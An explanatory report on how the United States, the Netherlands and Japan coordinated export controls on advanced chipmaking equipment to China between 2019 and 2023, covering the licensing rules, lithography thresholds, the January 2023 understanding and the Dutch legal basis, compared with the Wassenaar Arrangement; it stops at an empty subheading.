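# How fast the United States, the Netherlands and Japan coordinated chip export controls, compared with the Wassenaar Arrangement

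## Chipmaking equipment, export licences and the three countries that matter most

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to the other leading makers of these machines, reached an understanding with Washington in January 2023 and had their own controls in force by September. The older way to coordinate such controls is through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states founded in 1996. Its members agree control lists for conventional arms and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses) and change the lists only by consensus. Speed matters because a machine that ships before a control takes effect stays with its buyer and can keep making chips for years.

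### How an export control works

An export control is a rule that certain goods, software or technology may leave a country only with a government licence. Governments usually start with a control list, which describes items by technical thresholds such as the precision of a machine. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps the list. An exporter checks whether its product matches an entry on the list and whether that entry requires a licence for the destination country. If so, it applies for one.

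Whether an export licence is granted depends on the licensing policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each sale on its merits. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is a special reason to agree. *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes this as a ban in practice. In October 2022 the United States set a presumption of denial for advanced machines going to Chinese-owned factories in China, but case-by-case review for the same machines going to factories there whose owners were headquartered in a trusted country. Two governments with identical control lists can therefore restrict exports quite differently. Full alignment means that one state's controls match another's in items, destinations and licensing policy.

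Controls also differ in what triggers them. An item control applies to a machine regardless of who in the destination country wants to buy it. The October 2022 rule named 11 types of equipment that only factories for advanced chips need, and required a licence to send them to anyone in China.

An end-use control depends on what the buyer will do with the machine. CSIS gives the example of SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which had some plants making advanced chips and others making older ones. A supplier could ship a general-purpose machine to a plant making older chips without a licence, but an application to ship the same machine to an advanced plant faced a presumption of denial.

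Some export controls apply to specific buyers. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security adds firms to the Entity List when it has reasonable cause to believe that they are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy interests. Each entry has its own licensing policy, so a listed firm may still receive some goods.

Item controls are the simplest to police because a machine either meets the threshold or does not. End-use controls require knowledge of what goes on inside a Chinese factory, and *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), points out that American officials need permission from the Chinese authorities to inspect one. Buyers can get round a company list by setting up new companies. *Selling the Forges of the Future* (October 2025), an investigation by the US House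 Select Committee on the CCP, found signs that one American toolmaker's sales had moved from restricted Chinese firms to newer substitutes that Washington did not restrict until later. Item controls can also fall short, because engineers can get more out of a machine below the threshold than regulators expected.

### Why the machines are an input to AI

Training and running AI models takes large amounts of computing power, which requires chips with many very small transistors. The industry grades chips by "node", a label in nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) that roughly tracks how small their features are. A chip at a smaller node does the same computing with less electricity and in less space. The October 2022 rule set its threshold for logic chips, which do the calculating, at 16 nm and below. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a US advisory body, had judged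 this range the most useful for advanced AI in 2021.

Only a factory full of specialised machines can make such chips. IAPS puts the cost of a new one at $10–20 billion, of which equipment accounts for 70–80 percent. Inside, a thin disk of silicon called a wafer passes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines. Most of the work is a cycle that the factory repeats layer by layer:

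- **Deposition** tools coat the wafer with an extremely thin film of material. The most precise of them build the film up atom by atom.
- **Lithography** machines print the circuit pattern. A separate tool, the track, first spreads a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist over the wafer, and the lithography machine then projects the pattern onto it from a master plate, the photomask.
- **Etching** tools carve the printed pattern into the film, and cleaning tools strip away the leftover photoresist.
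- **Inspection** and measurement tools check the result for defects and misalignment between layers.

Polishing machines flatten the wafer dozens of times during production. If the tools for any step are missing, production stops, so a control on etching tools can in principle do as much damage as a control on lithography. But lithography gets the most attention because it is the hardest step to replace and the light it uses limits how fine a pattern the factory can print in one pass.

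The argument over controls involves five generations of lithography. I-line, the oldest, uses light with a wavelength of 365 nm and was in wide use by the mid-1980s. Krypton fluoride (KrF) machines reduced the wavelength to 248 nm in the late 1980s, and argon fluoride (ArF) machines reduced it to 193 nm in the late 1990s. Immersion machines, which followed in the mid-2000s, keep the 193 nm light but put a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. KrF, dry ArF and immersion all count as deep ultraviolet, or DUV. The fifth generation, extreme ultraviolet (EUV), was a much larger step. An EUV machine fires a laser at 50,000 droplets of tin a second to produce light at 13.5 nm, which it steers with mirrors because almost every material absorbs it. The Dutch company ASML, the only maker of EUV machines, needed 17 years and €6 billion of research to bring the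 technology to market.

Restricting EUV machines alone does not stop a factory from making advanced chips. Through multi-patterning, it can expose the same layer several times on an immersion machine, with slightly different patterns, to print features finer than a single exposure allows. SMIC used this method to produce and sell 7 nm chips in 2022 without EUV machines, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026). A 7 nm chip goes through more than 80 lithography steps, and the dozen or so most critical layers need two to four exposures each on an immersion machine. The extra exposures slow production and spoil wafers. The institute cites estimates that SMIC's 5 nm process is 40–50 percent more expensive than that of TSMC, the leading Taiwanese manufacturer, with as few as one chip in five usable. TrendForce (2025), a market research firm, places the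 practical limit of immersion at about 7 nm, below which cost and yield become hard to sustain.

Immersion DUV is a poor way to make AI chips, but it is possible for a buyer willing to bear the expense. The governments have therefore argued mostly about immersion machines and the deposition and etching tools used with them, and much less about EUV.

### Who makes them

The House Select Committee on the CCP reported that five companies hold an estimated 80–85 percent of the world market for chipmaking equipment. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025* still ranks these five as the largest, and puts the whole market that year at $136.2 billion and ASML's sales at $27.5 billion.

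The national shares are more telling when broken down by type of machine. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, calculated them from suppliers' worldwide revenue in 2024:

| Equipment | Largest shares of world sales, 2024 | The three countries together |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Netherlands 79%, Japan 17% | 96% |
| Dry etching | United States 59%, Japan 29% | 88% |
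| Deposition | United States 61%, Japan 15%, Netherlands 11% | 87% |

American firms also dominate inspection and process control. For some narrower types of equipment, one country supplies almost the whole market. Ashley Lin's *Beyond TSMC and EUV*, written for CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory, found that two Japanese firms supplied 96 percent of the tracks that apply photoresist, based on data from about 2021. Other countries supply important parts. The German firm Carl Zeiss SMT, for example, is ASML's only source of lenses and mirrors, but ASML ships the finished machines from the Netherlands, under a Dutch licence.

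China supplies most of the etching equipment that the three countries do not, and about half of the remaining deposition equipment. Between 2019 and 2024, its firms' market share rose from 2 to 7 percent in deposition and from about 2 to 11 percent in dry etching. They have made almost no headway in lithography, with 4 percent of sales even in I-line. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* puts Chinese makers' share of all equipment in 2023 at 3.2 percent worldwide and 9.6 percent in China, though some industry analysts put their share in China nearer 15 percent. The three countries together can therefore cut off most of the supply of advanced machines for now, and of advanced lithography for longer. They cannot count on this lasting. TechInsights reports that Chinese vendors have already picked up business where foreign suppliers cut back under the controls.

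### Why no one of them can do it alone for long

Backfilling means selling a customer what another country's firms are barred from selling. It is the standard objection to imposing export controls alone, and it is much stronger for some machines than for others.

The Netherlands can keep EUV machines out of China by itself, because nobody else makes them. But the Japanese firm Nikon had about 9 percent of the market for immersion machines in Lin's data, so a Dutch ban on those without a Japanese one would leave China a small alternative supplier. The United States faces a greater risk of losing sales to Japan in etching. Japan's Tokyo Electron held 60 percent of sales in one main class of etching tool, the kind that cuts insulating layers, while America's Lam Research held 36 percent. An American ban on those tools alone would hand the Chinese market to a competitor that was already larger.

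Where American firms had no real rival in 2022, foreign competitors would have taken longer to undermine the controls. According to CSIS, few Dutch or Japanese companies had tried to challenge entrenched American products, because the research would have cost billions of dollars, perhaps tens of billions, for a small share of an unprofitable market. Once Washington removed American firms from China, the same investment could win a monopoly in a large and growing market, and a company established there might then have challenged the Americans elsewhere. CSIS judged that China would probably have needed decades to replace the American equipment on its own, but might have needed only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. These are one think tank's untested estimates, but the reasoning explains the order in which the United States acted, since a unilateral control would work at first and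 then weaken at a rate that depended on how soon foreign firms decided to fill the gap.

There is some evidence that sales moved from American toolmakers to foreign ones. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had obtained sales data from all five toolmakers, found that the non-American companies substantially increased their revenue from restricted Chinese customers as Washington tightened the rules on American firms. The committee concluded that US controls had put US firms at a disadvantage. However, some of the Dutch and Japanese gains would have come without the controls, because Chinese factories were buying more from all suppliers in those years. CSIS found that the three big American toolmakers' revenue also grew faster in China than in the rest of the world.

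### How US rules reach foreign machines

Instead of persuading its allies, the United States can apply its own licensing to their products. It has two legal instruments for this, both in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

A foreign-made product falls under US export rules if its share of controlled US content exceeds the de minimis threshold. The threshold is 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and 10 percent for a few countries under US embargo, such as Iran. Controlled content means American parts that would themselves need a licence to go to the destination.

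Suppose a company outside the United States builds an etching machine and sells it to a Chinese factory for $10 million. The machine contains $3 million of American parts, but only $2 million worth would need a US licence if someone shipped them to China separately. The calculation is

$2 million ÷ $10 million × 100 = 20 percent,

and the machine stays outside US rules. Had all $3 million of parts been of the controlled kind, the share would be 30 percent and the machine would fall under them. The maker could then replace $500,000 of American parts with parts from elsewhere, come down to exactly 25 percent, and be out again. A percentage threshold therefore gives foreign toolmakers a reason to stop buying American components.

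In some cases, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has set the threshold for American content in foreign-made equipment at zero. For certain advanced chipmaking machines bound for China, one American-made chip of a listed type is enough to bring the machine under US export controls, unless an exemption applies. A $500 chip would make up 0.005 percent of the price of a $10 million etching machine.

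The foreign direct product rule extends US licensing to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, even if the goods contain no American parts. In December 2024, BIS added a version for chipmaking equipment in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This version covers a listed machine if it contains a chip from a plant that relies on essential equipment derived from specified US technology. For example, an etching machine of a listed type with no American parts still falls under US rules when it goes to China if its controller chip came from a Taiwanese factory that uses American deposition tools. Since nearly all chip factories use American tools, and all modern chipmaking machines contain chips, the House committee concluded that Washington could use this authority against any foreign chipmaking machine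 it chose.

Equipment that falls under US rules does not always need a licence. For certain lithography machines, the zero threshold for US content does not apply if the exporting country has put the machine on its own control list. An allied government can therefore keep its exporters under its own law by adopting a control itself. Even the American Enterprise Institute, which favours much tighter controls, calls extending the foreign direct product rule to allied lithography machines a last resort and warns that allies could see it as overreach.

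### Small groups, consensus and four dates

Coordination among the United States, the Netherlands and Japan is plurilateral, meaning that a small group of chosen states agrees among itself, outside any standing body. The three belong because of what their companies make. The Wassenaar Arrangement has a broad membership, and its consensus rule lets any single member stop a decision. Russia is a member, which IAPS notes limits the scope for new controls. A reluctant government can also do harm in a group of three, since its firms may supply what the others restrict, but it cannot prevent the other two from going ahead. The small group's controls have narrower coverage because they bind only its own exporters, whereas an item that Wassenaar adopts goes onto a list shared by 42 states.

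Four dates make it possible to compare the speed of such efforts:

- **First unilateral rule:** the day one state publishes a control without waiting for the others. For chipmaking equipment this was 7 October 2022.
- **Political understanding:** the day the governments settle in outline what each will do. The three reached theirs in late January 2023.
- **Published national rule:** the day each of the other states issues its own legal text, with the thresholds in it.
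- **Entry into force:** the day from which exporters in that state need a licence.

The date of the understanding is the least certain. The governments published no terms in January 2023, probably to give China less cause to retaliate, and some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because they had yet to work out some details. Published rules can also fail to show when a control tightens, since the Dutch government could move from case-by-case review to a presumption of denial without announcing it. The gap between publication and entry into force also matters, because Chinese buyers then know exactly which machines they are about to lose and can still order them.

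## From the 2019 Dutch refusal to the January 2023 understanding

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship a $150 million EUV machine to a customer in China, which press reports identified as SMIC, but ASML never shipped it. According to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. The Commerce Department audited the machine to see whether American parts made up more than 25 percent of its value, the de minimis threshold, and found that they did not.

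The United States could only try to persuade the Dutch government. Defense Department officials met their Dutch counterparts at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and again in January 2019. In June, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, to stop the sale. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, officials gave him a classified intelligence report on what might follow if China acquired the technology.

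By then ASML's licence had already expired, unused, on 30 June. The Dutch authorities would normally have considered a renewal within eight weeks, but they granted none. In early 2020 the company was still waiting for an answer to a new application. The government had therefore refused in 2019 by letting the licence lapse, without an announcement or a new rule. A foreign ministry spokeswoman said only that the government had sovereign discretion over such licences. The refusal came less than a year after the first of the embassy meetings that Reuters reported.

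### Why the control list covered EUV but not immersion machines

The Dutch government could act this quietly because EUV machines were on the Wassenaar Arrangement's control list and so already needed a licence. The Arrangement's members agree to require a licence to export anything on that list, but under its founding documents each state decides for itself whether to grant one.

The entry for lithography machines, in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022), has two tests. A machine needs a licence if it meets either one:

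- its light source has a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, or
- it can print a pattern with a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less.

The list prescribes how to calculate the feature size:

$\text{feature size} = 0.35 \times \text{wavelength} \div \text{numerical aperture}$

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus on the wafer, and a wider cone gives a finer image. EUV light, at 13.5 nm, easily meets the first test. It also meets the second, since a standard EUV machine has an aperture of 0.33, for which the formula gives about 14 nm.

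Immersion machines fail both tests, narrowly. Their light is exactly 193 nm, and the entry requires something shorter. The best of them have an aperture of 1.35, so the calculation is

$0.35 \times 193 \div 1.35 \approx 50$ nm,

which is 5 nm too coarse. Better lenses would not change the result. To get down to 45 nm, a machine would need an aperture of 1.5, but the aperture cannot exceed the refractive index of whatever lies between the lens and the wafer. For water and light of this wavelength, that index is about 1.44. The lowest figure the formula can give for a water-immersion machine is therefore about 47 nm.

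Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, has argued that immersion machines, dry ArF machines and even some KrF machines can print below 45 nm with multi-patterning. CSIS replied that making advanced chips with only older machines would be very hard to do at a competitive price, and that the prescribed formula ignores multi-patterning. SMIC's 7 nm chips from 2022 suggest that Patel was closer to the truth about immersion machines, at least for a buyer who does not need to make a profit.

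To restrict immersion machines, the Dutch government therefore needed a legal basis outside the Wassenaar list. It could not expect to change the list, because Russia had made clear that it would veto amendments. The European Union's list did not provide that basis either, because it used the same two tests for lithography machines as the Wassenaar list, with the same factor of 0.35, as a January 2022 correction shows (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022). A new EU-wide prohibition would have needed the consent of every member state.

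The Netherlands could impose controls on its own, though lawyers and analysts cited different provisions of the EU's dual-use regulation. CSIS, which had interviewed the Dutch trade lawyer Sebastiaan Bennink, cited Article 4. It lets a member state require a licence for unlisted items that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. The law firm Mayer Brown cited Article 9, which allows national controls on grounds of public security. Under Article 4, the cabinet could act without a vote in the Dutch parliament, where its majority was thin. ASML, however, thought parliament would have to pass new laws.

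### American requests before October 2022

The proposal to extend the Dutch restriction to immersion machines and bring in Japan was public by early 2021. In *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) recommended that the State and Commerce departments align US, Dutch and Japanese policies around a presumption of denial for exports of EUV and immersion machines to China. The commission also wanted to cover specialised EUV components, such as light sources and mirrors, and the tools that apply photoresist.

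The commission wanted Washington to seek Dutch and Japanese agreement on lithography first. Depending on their answer, and on a review of existing US controls, Washington could then consider controls on other equipment. The Biden administration instead restricted American equipment first and settled lithography with the allies afterwards.

The commission also foresaw delays because many allies lacked the domestic legal authority to impose export controls alone and left such decisions to Wassenaar or the European Union. It urged the State and Commerce departments to press these allies to change their laws. Two years later, lawyers were still discussing the legal basis for Dutch controls, as the two readings of the EU regulation show.

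The Swedish think tank ISDP (2023) says that the Biden administration courted key partners for some time after the commission reported. The earliest dated request in the public record came in late May and early June 2022, when Deputy Commerce Secretary Don Graves visited the Netherlands and Belgium and met ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink. According to Bloomberg's *US Wants Dutch Supplier to Stop Selling Chipmaking Gear to China* (2022), the Americans wanted a ban on selling immersion machines to China, and the Dutch had not agreed to any further restriction. A day later, Bloomberg (2022) reported that American officials were also pressing Japan over the same technology.

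The Dutch had much more to lose than the Japanese on immersion machines. In 2021 ASML sold 81 of them and Nikon sold four. Factories in China, both Chinese and foreign-owned, provided 14.7 percent of ASML's revenue that year. Wennink opposed a ban, arguing that the technology was already mature, and Rutte said in June 2022 that he was against reconsidering trade relations with China. CSIS's *A Seismic Shift*, a late-2022 analysis, describes that year's allied discussions before October as inconclusive.

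How long the effort took depends on the starting point. The understanding of 27 January 2023 came almost two years after the commission's recommendation, but the commission was an advisory body, and its recommendation was not yet a request from one government to another. Counting from Graves's visit gives about eight months. That is probably too short, since an ASML spokeswoman told Bloomberg in July 2022 that the discussion was "not new". Counting from the American rule of 7 October 2022 gives 112 days, but leaves out the months in which the United States had asked without success.

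### The equipment rules of 7 October 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) restricted both chips and the equipment to make them. For equipment, it defined an advanced factory by what it produced. A factory in China counted as advanced if it made any of the following:

- **Logic chips** at 16 or 14 nm or below, or with "non-planar" transistors, which rise above the surface of the silicon instead of lying flat on it.
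- **DRAM**, the short-term memory of a computer, at 18 nm half-pitch or less. Half-pitch is half the distance between repeated features on the chip.
- **NAND**, the long-term storage memory that manufacturers build up in layers, with 128 layers or more.

The rule then controlled equipment in several overlapping ways. A new category on the US control list, 3B090, covered the 11 types of machine that required a licence for any buyer in China.

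For all other items, the licence requirement depended on the end use. An exporter needed a licence for any item under US jurisdiction if it knew the item would help develop or make chips at an advanced factory. If the exporter did not know whether the factory was advanced, it still needed a licence for chipmaking equipment, materials, software and technology. Another end-use control covered items for building chipmaking equipment in China, to keep Chinese toolmakers from using American parts to build replacements for the American machines.

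From 12 October, American citizens, residents and companies also needed a licence to ship foreign-made items to advanced Chinese factories, help others do so, or service such items there, even when the items were outside US export rules. This affected foreign toolmakers that employed Americans. CSIS notes that ASML reportedly told its US staff to stop serving Chinese customers while it studied the rules.

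The Bureau made the equipment controls effective on the day it announced them. It declined to use a procedure for emerging technologies that would have required public comment first, citing the urgency of countering China's actions. It took comments afterwards, until 12 December. Goods already on the dock or in transit on 7 October could go ahead under the old terms if they left before 7 November.

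The Bureau expected only about 50 additional licence applications a year for 3B090 equipment, compared with 1,600 for advanced chips and computers. Presumably, few firms would apply for a licence they expected the Bureau to refuse. The Bureau also promised to replace its own controls with multilateral ones if an international regime adopted controls on the same items, but that was unlikely with Russia blocking changes at Wassenaar.

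Dutch and Japanese machines remained largely outside the rule. Its new versions of the foreign direct product rule applied to certain advanced chips made abroad but not to the machines that make them (Swanson, *Netherlands and Japan Said to Join U.S. in Curbing Chip Technology*, 2023). On 19 October ASML's chief financial officer said the direct effect on the company would be "fairly limited", because it was a European company with little US technology in its products (Bloomberg, *ASML Sees ‘Fairly Limited’ Impact From Latest US Curbs on China*, 2022). The American toolmakers had suddenly lost part of their Chinese business, while their Dutch and Japanese competitors could go on selling.

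### Why Washington moved first

CSIS gives two reasons why the United States acted without its allies. The United States needed to act quickly, because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in anticipation of controls. It also wanted to show that it would not ask its allies to bear costs it was unwilling to bear itself.

American aims had also become more ambitious. In 2021 the commission had wanted to keep the United States two generations ahead of China in chipmaking. By late 2022 the national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". That goal made each further month of Chinese purchases look more damaging.

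Supporters of the rule also argued that long negotiations would have given China time to prepare and to try to divide the allies, and might still have produced a weak common position. Critics replied that allies would be more willing to follow agreed principles than a decision already made in Washington. *Towards a Chip-Alliance?* (Bruni and Carrozza, 2023) reports complaints that the United States had not consulted its allies or industry beforehand, while CSIS says that the United States designed the controls after consulting key allies. Both accounts can be partly true, because American officials had held talks with the allies but admitted in October that they had secured no commitments.

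The risk was that Dutch and Japanese firms would develop replacements for the American machines. US officials acknowledged that their controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join. Alan Estevez, the under secretary of commerce in charge of export controls, said he was confident of an agreement before foreign substitutes were ready. Even a poor negotiation had a fair chance of finishing in time, because developing a new machine takes years. But the Netherlands and Japan could meanwhile keep selling the machines they already made, especially immersion lithography machines, so any delay immediately weakened the controls.

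### Sixteen weeks of talks

According to CSIS, Washington wanted its allies to keep their companies from making the sales to China that American firms had lost, and to stop exporting their own advanced lithography machines there. Only the second request would cost ASML and Nikon existing business.

The Dutch government wanted to decide for itself and to protect ASML. Japan's toolmakers had more at stake in China than ASML did. Bruni and Carrozza cite an estimate by the country's industry association that about 33 percent of Japanese-made chipmaking equipment went to China. Emily Benson of CSIS told Swanson that both governments also worried that foreign competitors would replace their firms if they left the Chinese market. The Americans, in turn, feared that Dutch and Japanese firms would replace American ones there.

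In late October, Estevez said he expected a deal in the near term. On 2 November, *US to Amp Up Pressure on Dutch to Block Chip Gear Sales* (Leonard, Koc and Wu, 2022) reported that Estevez and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council would travel to the Netherlands that month, but that the people involved did not expect this round of talks to produce an agreement.

In November 2022, the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the newspaper NRC that the Netherlands "won't copy the American measures one-to-one", as the journalist van Gerven reported. However, according to the South China Morning Post's *Dutch minister says can’t blindly follow US diktat on China chip export*, she said in the same interview that the government would probably introduce some controls of its own and needed more time to decide on them. On 22 November she told parliament that the country would make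 its own decision on ASML's sales, and Bloomberg's *Dutch Resist U.S. Call to Ban More Chip Equipment Sales to China* (2022) treated this as further evidence of resistance.

But in December Bloomberg reported that new Dutch controls could come as early as January, although talks were still going on, according to Lu's *ASML undaunted by Dutch export controls?* ASML's CEO, Wennink, objected publicly. "Maybe they think we should come across the table, but ASML has already sacrificed," he told NRC on 13 December, according to Reuters' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022). He meant the EUV sales that the company had given up under American pressure.

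In January 2023 President Joe Biden met the Japanese prime minister, Fumio Kishida, and then Rutte, and pressed both for tighter controls. That month Schreinemacher said on television that the Netherlands would not summarily accept the American rules and was consulting European and Asian allies. But Reuters' *Netherlands won't summarily agree to US export restrictions on China* also quoted her referring to "justified worries". On 27 January, Sullivan led talks in Washington with Dutch and Japanese officials, and people familiar with the outcome told reporters that the three countries had agreed.

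#### What they agreed

No government published the terms, so what is known comes from unnamed sources and inference. Sources with knowledge of the deal confirmed to CSIS that it included a restriction on exports of advanced lithography equipment to China and an agreement not to backfill American sales. Swanson's source said the deal included at least some limits on DUV machines. Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023), citing press reports, says the Netherlands would stop ASML from selling at least some immersion machines and Japan would set similar limits on Nikon.

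CSIS inferred the rest from circumstantial evidence. It expected the controls to cover immersion machines but not dry ArF or KrF machines, because the 2021 commission had drawn the line there and because a narrower control would be easier to extend to the rest of Europe. It thought the deal probably also covered components, and possibly technical advice. The terms may not have been final. Bruni and Carrozza wrote in mid-February that the three countries still had to agree on them and that this could take months, if not years.

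Some officials preferred the word "understanding" to "deal", and it fits because the three countries had agreed on a direction and on the main types of machine, but each would write its own measures under its own law. Benson expected that it might take months or years for their controls to mirror one another. The regulations that followed in 2023 were the first official texts that let people outside the talks check what the allies had accepted.

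#### Why they published nothing

John Kirby, the National Security Council's spokesman, confirmed that the talks had taken place but would not say whether they had produced a deal. *Biden’s huge computer chips campaign against China has won over the Dutch* (Durbin and Madhani, 2023) quotes Rutte telling a press conference a few days earlier that the material was so sensitive that his government "chooses to communicate about it very carefully". A month after the meeting, Japan's economy ministry had made no official announcement, though press reports said that new controls would come in the spring and would not mention China by name.

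A person familiar with the talks attributed the silence to Dutch and Japanese fears of Chinese retaliation, according to Mayer Brown. Both countries had companies doing business in China, and China had punished countries with trade restrictions before. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said in January that he hoped "the relevant countries will do the right thing", uphold the multilateral trade regime and so protect "their own long-term interests". China had also announced that it would challenge the American controls at the World Trade Organization.

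### Why the allies agreed

Neither the Netherlands nor Japan fully explained its reasons in public. The timing of events and remarks by people with an interest in the outcome support several explanations, some better than others.

One explanation is that the allies shared Washington's security concerns. Schreinemacher's "justified worries" and Dutch conduct in 2019 support this explanation. Clingendael Spectator's *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy* reports that the United States argued then that the most advanced machines could make chips for highly advanced weapons, and that Rutte agreed after seeing the intelligence report. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 had since led the allies to restrict technology exports to Russia on a scale few would have expected a year earlier. But these concerns do not explain the timing. Rutte knew of the American intelligence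 in 2019, and the war was several months old when he opposed rethinking trade with China in June 2022.

American legal leverage had little direct effect on the machines. The 25 percent threshold had failed to cover ASML's EUV machine in 2019, and the foreign direct product rule of October 2022 did not apply to foreign chipmaking equipment. The control on American staff inconvenienced ASML, but by its own account not seriously. The allies could see, however, that Washington had just extended its jurisdiction over foreign-made chips and might do the same for machines. The record of the talks contains no explicit threat to do so, so how much this possibility influenced the allies is a guess. There is better evidence of ordinary diplomatic pressure. Dick Schoof, Rutte's successor, said two years later that the Biden administration had "pushed very hard", in Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on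 ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025).

CSIS puts more weight on the American decision to bear costs first. This fits the timing, since months of requests before October produced nothing and an understanding came sixteen weeks afterwards. Before October, Washington was asking ASML and Nikon to give up sales while American toolmakers still sold most of their range to China. Afterwards it could point to its own losses. Wennink's complaint shows the limits of this argument, because from the Dutch side ASML had already gone without EUV sales to China for three years. The American withdrawal also made it more profitable for the allies to stay out, and their decision to join anyway suggests that something else offset that incentive.

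It probably helped that the Dutch and Japanese governments agreed at the same time, because each could assure its own company that the company's only foreign competitor in immersion machines would not take the business. In December 2022 the United States also added SMEE, the leading Chinese maker of lithography machines, to the Entity List. CSIS thinks this helped persuade the allies, because it cut SMEE's access to foreign light sources, mirrors and other components, making it less likely that a Chinese firm would soon replace ASML and Nikon.

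Secrecy made it easier to agree, but it cannot have been the reason for agreeing. It gave China no signed document to retaliate against and let each government present its later rules as its own decision. CSIS credits the Biden administration with keeping the terms secret out of respect for its allies' wishes. The talks themselves were publicly known, since newspapers had reported the American requests in July, the Dutch visit in November and the likely date of new controls in December. On 29 January ASML said it knew no details of the agreement. Its Chinese customers now had good reason to expect controls on immersion machines, and they could still order the machines.

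## How the understanding became Dutch and Japanese law in 2023

The Dutch and Japanese governments carried out the January 2023 understanding under existing powers, without needing new laws or waiting for the Wassenaar Arrangement. Even so, Japan's controls took effect only on 23 July and the Dutch controls on 1 September, whereas the American equipment controls had applied from the day they were announced.

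### The Dutch letter of 8 March

On 8 March 2023 the Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, told the lower house of parliament that new export controls were coming. In her letter, the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2023), she described the technologies only in outline, as deposition and the most advanced immersion DUV lithography. She gave no thresholds and promised the full text before the summer.

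She wrote that the government would have preferred a multilateral control and would submit proposals to Wassenaar. Anything Wassenaar adopted would later be added automatically to the EU's list. But she thought consensus was unlikely, since Russia could block a proposal, and she wanted the technology under control as soon as possible. The government would therefore set up a national control list in parallel.

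The Dutch cabinet had laid some of the groundwork before the January understanding. On 1 December 2022, during the talks with Washington, it sent parliament a framework for chip technology exports with three aims: to keep Dutch goods out of undesirable end uses such as weapons, to avoid long-term strategic dependencies, and to preserve Dutch technological leadership. Officials were to weigh each licence application against all three.

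On the day of the March letter, ASML told investors in its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023) that it would need licences for its most advanced immersion systems, and that turning the controls into legislation would take time. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China*, expected the controls to take effect in June.

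### Why one member state could act alone

The EU's dual-use regulation requires a licence for items in its Annex I, which follows the lists of Wassenaar and similar bodies. According to the European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024), the EU had no general power to add items that those bodies had not agreed on. The main exception, for surveillance technology, would have required coordinated action by every member state.

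Individual member states had more freedom. Three articles of the regulation, which Respectus' *EU* (2024) reproduces, deal with items outside Annex I:

- **Article 4** depends on the intended use. An exporter needs a licence if the authorities have told it that an item may be meant for weapons of mass destruction, for the missiles that carry them, or for certain military uses, chiefly in countries under an arms embargo.
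- **Article 9** lets a member state require a licence for any unlisted dual-use item "for reasons of public security" or for human rights considerations.
- **Article 10** lets other member states make use of the first state's list. Once the Commission has published it, they can require a licence for an item on it by telling an exporter that the item may be meant for uses that threaten public security or human rights.

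Lawyers had disagreed over whether the Dutch would rely on Article 4 or Article 9. The minister chose Article 9, which let officials name a type of machine and require a licence for every export of it. Article 4 suited the purpose less well because officials would have had to find a suspect use for each sale, and a Chinese factory that makes phone processors is not obviously a weapons project.

Article 9 also required no EU vote. A member state must notify the Commission and the other members "without delay" after it adopts a measure, and give its reasons. It does not have to consult them beforehand, which the Commission criticises in its white paper as a weakness of the system.

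Dutch law provided the other half of the authority. The Staatsblad's *Besluit strategische goederen* (2008), the Dutch decree on strategic goods, lets the responsible minister require a licence for unlisted dual-use goods on the same two grounds as Article 9, by ministerial regulation and without a parliamentary vote. This power had existed for fifteen years, though ASML had thought that parliament would have to pass new laws. By contrast, the Commission found that some EU member states had no legal basis in their own law for using Article 9.

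The customs law behind the decree covers only physical goods that cross a border, so the decree's drafters left electronic transfers of software and technology, and technical assistance, to separate legislation. The 2023 regulation still listed software and technology. An amendment in the Staatscourant (2025), the government gazette, named the Strategic Services Act as a second legal basis, which suggests that officials saw a gap in the first.

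Article 9 probably also influenced how the government justified its rule. The explanatory note to the regulation refers to advanced weapons, international peace and the long-term security of the Netherlands and its allies. It does not mention preserving Dutch technological leadership, one of the three aims set out in December. A commercial motive would have been hard to defend because Article 9 allows only public security and human rights as grounds.

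#### How far the Dutch list spread in Europe

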